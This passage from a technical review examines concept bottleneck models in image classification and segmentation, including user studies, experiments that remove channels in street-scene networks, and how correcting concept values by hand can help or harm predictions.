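
The main weakness is that people also saw the image. A control group that saw the image without the text might have guessed many of the errors, for instance because classifiers often miss small objects. The program's input also included both the image and the encoded text, so it has the same problem.

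Bucher and colleagues also measured how discarding suspicious labels changed the classifier's mean average precision on these images. It rose from 54.3% to 84.2% when people chose 4% of the labels to discard. When 7% were discarded, it rose to 79.8% if the program chose them and 66.1% if they were chosen by the classifier's own confidence. These discard rates do not match the counts in the table, where people flagged only about 1% of the labels. Unlike in the street-scene experiment, the program did better than the classifier's confidence. But this program was trained on examples of errors and received the image as input, so the improvement may not be due to the text.

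### Later user studies

An explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this for a system that looks for defects in industrial products. In a study with 32 people, an explanation counted as misleading if the user found it helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was correct. The concept bottleneck's explanations were misleading 3.1% of the time, less often than those of two systems that used language models to describe defects. Users also saw a heatmap when one was available, so the concepts may not fully explain the low rate.

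*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether seeing concepts helps people resist a model's errors. Across two studies, 705 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two sparrow species. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" in a bird. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two.

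When the model got an email wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same (83% and 81%). For birds, seeing the concepts made no significant difference when the model was wrong, even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen pictures that clearly showed all six features. Both tasks were much simpler than checking a street scene with 70 concepts and 19 classes.

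## What happened when channels were changed by hand

A bottleneck also lets people change a channel's values and rerun the later layers. They can remove the evidence for a concept, for instance by setting every positive "building window" value to zero. If the network uses that evidence, its output should get worse. They can also correct a wrong value, for instance by raising "leg" where the network failed to detect a leg. If the later layers use the concept as its name suggests, the output should usually get better.

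Removing channels is a weaker test than correcting them, because it shows only that the network depends on the channels. If the names of the "building window" and "building roof" channels were swapped, removing both would give the same result, but correcting either one would put the right value in the wrong channel.

### Removing the evidence for a class

Losch and colleagues ran a removal experiment in 2019 as a sanity check. They set all positive values of the concepts related to one class to zero and recomputed the segmentation. They reasoned that if the network had learned a sensible link between concepts and classes, most pixels of that class should then be mislabeled. They did this for four classes on the whole Cityscapes validation set, with the bottleneck after block 4 and after the pyramid. The table gives the IoU of six classes, in percent.

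| Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4: building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4: car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4: motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4: bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
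| Pyramid: building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Pyramid: car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid: motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid: bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

The first row seems to belong only to the block 4 network. In the pyramid network, "truck" stays between 70.1 and 71.2 whichever of the building, motorbike or bicycle concepts are missing, so its normal score is probably about 71, not 81.1.

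With the bottleneck after block 4, "building" and "car" both fall to 0.0 without the building and car channels, so the network depends completely on those channels for these two classes. The effect is fairly specific, since removing the motorbike concepts lowers "building" by only 0.2 points and "car" by 0.4.

After the pyramid, "building" falls only to 25.5, so the network still labels at least a quarter of the building pixels correctly. Some of the remaining evidence may be legitimate, because Losch and colleagues removed the channels for building parts but kept those for materials such as brick and glass. But the material channels also remained at block 4, where the network labeled no building pixels correctly. The other channels after the pyramid may contain more information about buildings than their names suggest, because half of the detectors' input there describes the surroundings.

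### Side effects

Removing the concepts for one class sometimes lowered another class's score almost as much. "Wall" fell from 51.4 to 2.8 without the building concepts, "truck" from 81.1 to 5.6 without the car concepts, and "motorbike" from 63.2 to 11.6 without the bicycle concepts.

A fall in IoU can have two causes. The network may no longer recognise walls, or it may still recognise them but also label buildings as walls. If the number of correctly labelled pixels stays the same, the new false positives needed for each of them are

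1/(new IoU) − 1/(old IoU).

For "wall" this gives 1/0.028 − 1/0.514, or about 34.

| Concepts removed at block 4 | Class affected | IoU | False positives needed per correct pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Wall | 51.4 → 2.8 | 34 |
| Car | Truck | 81.1 → 5.6 | 17 |
| Bicycle | Motorbike | 63.2 → 11.6 | 7 |
| Car | Wall | 51.4 → 33.4 | 1.0 |
| Building | Truck | 81.1 → 67.5 | 0.2 |

The whole fall in the "wall" score could come from buildings relabelled as wall, because buildings fill much of a typical street image and free-standing walls very little. In the one image that Losch and colleagues show, the block 4 network does label the building as wall, while the pyramid network labels it as sky. Wall is a reasonable alternative label for a large upright surface, and one of the five removed channels, "building wall", could sensibly serve both classes. This side effect is therefore no reason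 to distrust the channels.

The fall in "truck" is also understandable. Trucks have only two channels of their own, "wheel" and "windshield", so the network probably uses "car door" and "car headlight" to recognize trucks as well. This fall matters more because an engineer who turns down the car channels to remove a falsely detected car may also make the network miss a real truck.

Losch and colleagues explain the link between bicycles and motorbikes by their shared wheels and handlebars. This is sensible, but shared parts should produce an effect in both directions, and removing the motorbike concepts lowers the score for "bicycle" by only 2.1 points. False positives may explain the asymmetry better. Cityscapes has far more bicycle pixels than motorbike pixels, so misclassifying bicycles as motorbikes would greatly lower the score for "motorbike", while the reverse mistake would hardly affect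 "bicycle".

The drop in "wall" IoU from 51.4 to 33.4 after the car concepts were removed is harder to explain, because cars and walls share no listed parts. Either the network partly relies on the car channels to find walls, or it labels some cars as walls without them. In both cases, the car channels don't control the car class independently of other classes. A table showing which labels the pixels changed to would have settled most of these questions, but the paper reports only IoU.

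### What zero means

The experiment treats zero as "no evidence", but training the detectors doesn't give zero that meaning. Adding the same constant to all the raw scores doesn't change the softmax in the training loss, so the part labels determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies. Suppose a "building roof" channel is usually at 4 on roofs and at −6 elsewhere. Setting the 4 to 0 removes less than half of the difference, so the edit is too weak and leaves the channel well above its usual value for other parts of the street. If another channel is usually at 9 on its concept and at 2 elsewhere, the same edit is too strong because zero is below the channel's normal value for "absent".

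The downstream layers were also never trained on such inputs. It is odd for an image of a real building with bricks and glass to have no positive value for any building part, so the score of 0.0 may partly reflect how the network processes unusual inputs. Losch and colleagues addressed this kind of risk in their error analysis. They compared mistakes with real, correctly labelled samples because invented values might act as adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make errors without looking different to a person. For the removal experiment, they could have set each channel to its typical value at places without the concept. They did not repeat the experiment in their 2021 version.

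The 2019 paper also includes the question "does adding this semantic evidence flip the classification result to the correct label?", but it reports only results from removing evidence. The person in the doorway would have been an obvious test case, because the values for "leg", "torso" and "foot" were all too low there.

### Exact edits in a linear model

In the street-scene networks, one has to rerun several layers to find out what an edit does. In SIAM, the landscape model of Marcos and colleagues, the effect follows from the formula for the rating. If someone changes attribute i at position p by δ, the rating changes by

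wᵢ·Tᵢ(p)·δ,

whatever else is in the picture.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect for the picture in which SIAM labelled a reflection in water as road. If "road" has a value of 2 at six positions on the water, and the combined weight wᵢTᵢ(p) is −0.03 at each, the false road contributes 6 × 2 × (−0.03) = −0.36 points to the rating. Setting the six values to 0 then raises the rating by 0.36.

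But a raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, so zero does not mean "absent" here either. The user has to decide what the right value is, and can then calculate the change in the rating exactly. If places without roads usually have a value of −3, each of the six values should fall by 5, which raises the rating by 6 × (−5) × (−0.03) = 0.90. The user might also raise "still water" from −1 to 2 at the same positions. With a weight of 0.02, that adds 6 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.36, for a total of 1.26 regardless of the order of the edits.

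Changing channels by hand is easier when the final step receives probabilities. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a linear classifier with such inputs. Correcting a concept from its predicted probability q to its true value c changes each class score by (c − q) times the concept's weight for that class. If a concept is present but the network gives it a probability of 0.3, and its weight for a class is 2, the correction adds (1 − 0.3) × 2 = 1.4 to that class's score.

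These calculations describe the model, not the landscape. If a council took down a power line, a new photograph would differ in many ways, and the ResNet would recompute all 33 maps. People's opinion of the view might not change by the amount the "wire" weights imply, because SIAM learned those weights from places with wires, which may differ from places without them in other ways. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for knee x-rays. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

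### Corrections on x-rays and birds

Marcos and colleagues reported no changes to channels by hand, so the first systematic evidence on correction comes from Koh and colleagues' 2020 work on concept bottlenecks. They simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset.

In the x-ray task, the model uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues first corrected each concept separately on validation images and ranked the concepts by how much this helped. They then corrected the concepts in that order on the test images. The first two corrections reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

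How much it helped to correct the concepts depended on how the model was trained. A final step trained on true concept values had a slightly higher error without corrections (0.435, against 0.418 for the other two methods) but the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, probably because only it had learned from true values. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a hundredth of its usual weight in joint training, correcting all the concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

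Koh and colleagues also replaced the small network that computes the severity with a linear step. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections became less effective, and they could not explain why. Edits are therefore not necessarily more useful when a linear step makes their effect easy to calculate.

The final step of the bird classifier receives raw scores for 112 yes-or-no attributes, so Koh and colleagues faced the same problem that setting channels to zero caused in street scenes. They replaced each score with the channel's 5th percentile over the training images if the attribute was absent, and with the 95th percentile if it was present. This kept each value within the range that the final step received in training. They corrected related attributes together, such as all wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain.

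Corrections by hand did not help the jointly trained version, which passed on raw scores. Koh and colleagues then trained another version that passed on probabilities. Its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%, but corrections now helped. The street-scene networks also pass on raw scores, which may well make them harder to correct.

The bird results are probably too optimistic. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, except for body parts hidden in the photograph, so each correction partly revealed the species. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 99.8% accuracy after correcting every concept of a cleanly trained model. True annotations of individual pictures identify the species only about 37% of the time, so corrections based on what is visible in one picture would presumably achieve much less.

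The same paper tested how sensitive corrections are to bad labels. With 40% noise in the training labels, a model with every concept corrected was less accurate than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. Even small mistakes by the person making the corrections reduced accuracy much further.

### When a true value makes the answer worse

Correcting a channel can make the output worse even when the new value is accurate, because errors in different channels can cancel out. Suppose a model adds two concept values that should both be 1, so the correct output is 2. If it predicts 0.4 and 1.6, its output is still 2. Correcting only the first value raises the output to 2.6, and correcting the second as well brings it back to 2.

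*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found that standard models can make more errors after several corrections, and attributes this to leakage, meaning that the concept values carry extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that when training penalised this extra information, accuracy rose with every corrected group of concepts.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied models that have unnamed channels next to the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage in such models should be harmless if the unnamed channels contain all the relevant information that the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in its own channel. Verghese and colleagues proved that these two conditions aren't enough. For any probability p below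 one half and any number n, they construct a case in which the model gets a concept wrong with probability p and correcting it raises the mean squared error by at least n·p. The harm therefore has no upper limit, even when the two conditions hold almost perfectly. Correcting a concept leaves the unnamed channels as they were, and the final step may handle the new combination badly.

The proof uses artificial cases, but in experiments Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concept list was less complete. Training the model to do well with all concepts corrected did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Partial corrections are the usual kind in practice, because checking 70 channels at every location in a street scene is impractical. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the loss, which greatly reduced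 the harm.

Lai and colleagues show why less harm is not always an improvement. They split the effect of corrections into two parts:

error after correction = error before correction + harm − gain.

If a model ignores every correction, corrections neither harm nor help it. On breast ultrasound images, Lai and colleagues compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. In all 21 comparisons, training for the worst correction reduced the harm but reduced the gain by even more. They also tested Verghese and colleagues' penalty on 80 sets of bird attributes. In all 80, it reduced the harm but increased the loss, almost entirely because the predictions were already worse before any correction.

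*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that rely more on their concept values gain more from correct edits and lose more from wrong ones. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) randomly corrupted half of the concepts in two bird classifiers. The classifier whose detectors had trained without the species labels lost nearly all its accuracy, while the jointly trained one lost very little. The jointly trained classifier was much more accurate before the corruption (89.0% against 77.1%), but editing its concepts would influence it less.

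### Adding evidence in scenes and concept maps

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses a question close to the one Losch and colleagues left open. It adds a fixed amount to every concept labelled as present in an image and leaves the others unchanged.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
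| Birds | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

Adding true evidence clearly helps overall, but on birds it also spoils about one in ten correct answers.

For scenes, the evidence consists of single examples. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a picture of a locker room that the model labelled a server room. Suppressing "electrical equipment" changed the answer only when the method also suppressed the more specific concepts "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment". The street-scene bottleneck has a similar problem, since correcting "wheel" involves six wheel channels.

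Benou and Riklin Raviv let a user edit a concept's map within a chosen region. The user defines a mask I, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and adds βI to the map. A positive β strengthens the concept there, and a negative β weakens it. In their example, the network labelled a traffic light as a parking meter after detecting mostly sign-related concepts around the light. They raised the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 in that region, and the label became correct.

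This shows that local edits can work, but it is weak evidence that the concepts match their names. Benou and Riklin Raviv chose two concepts they knew were associated with the right class. In a linear final step, raising a concept that favours one class over all the others will eventually produce that class, even if the concept is misnamed. It is also unclear how a still photograph could show an ability to change colour. A better test would apply edits based on part labels to many pictures, including correctly classified ones, and count how many answers the edits fix and how many they spoil. Nobody seems to have published such a test for segmentation, although the 100 street images with labelled parts would be enough for a small one.
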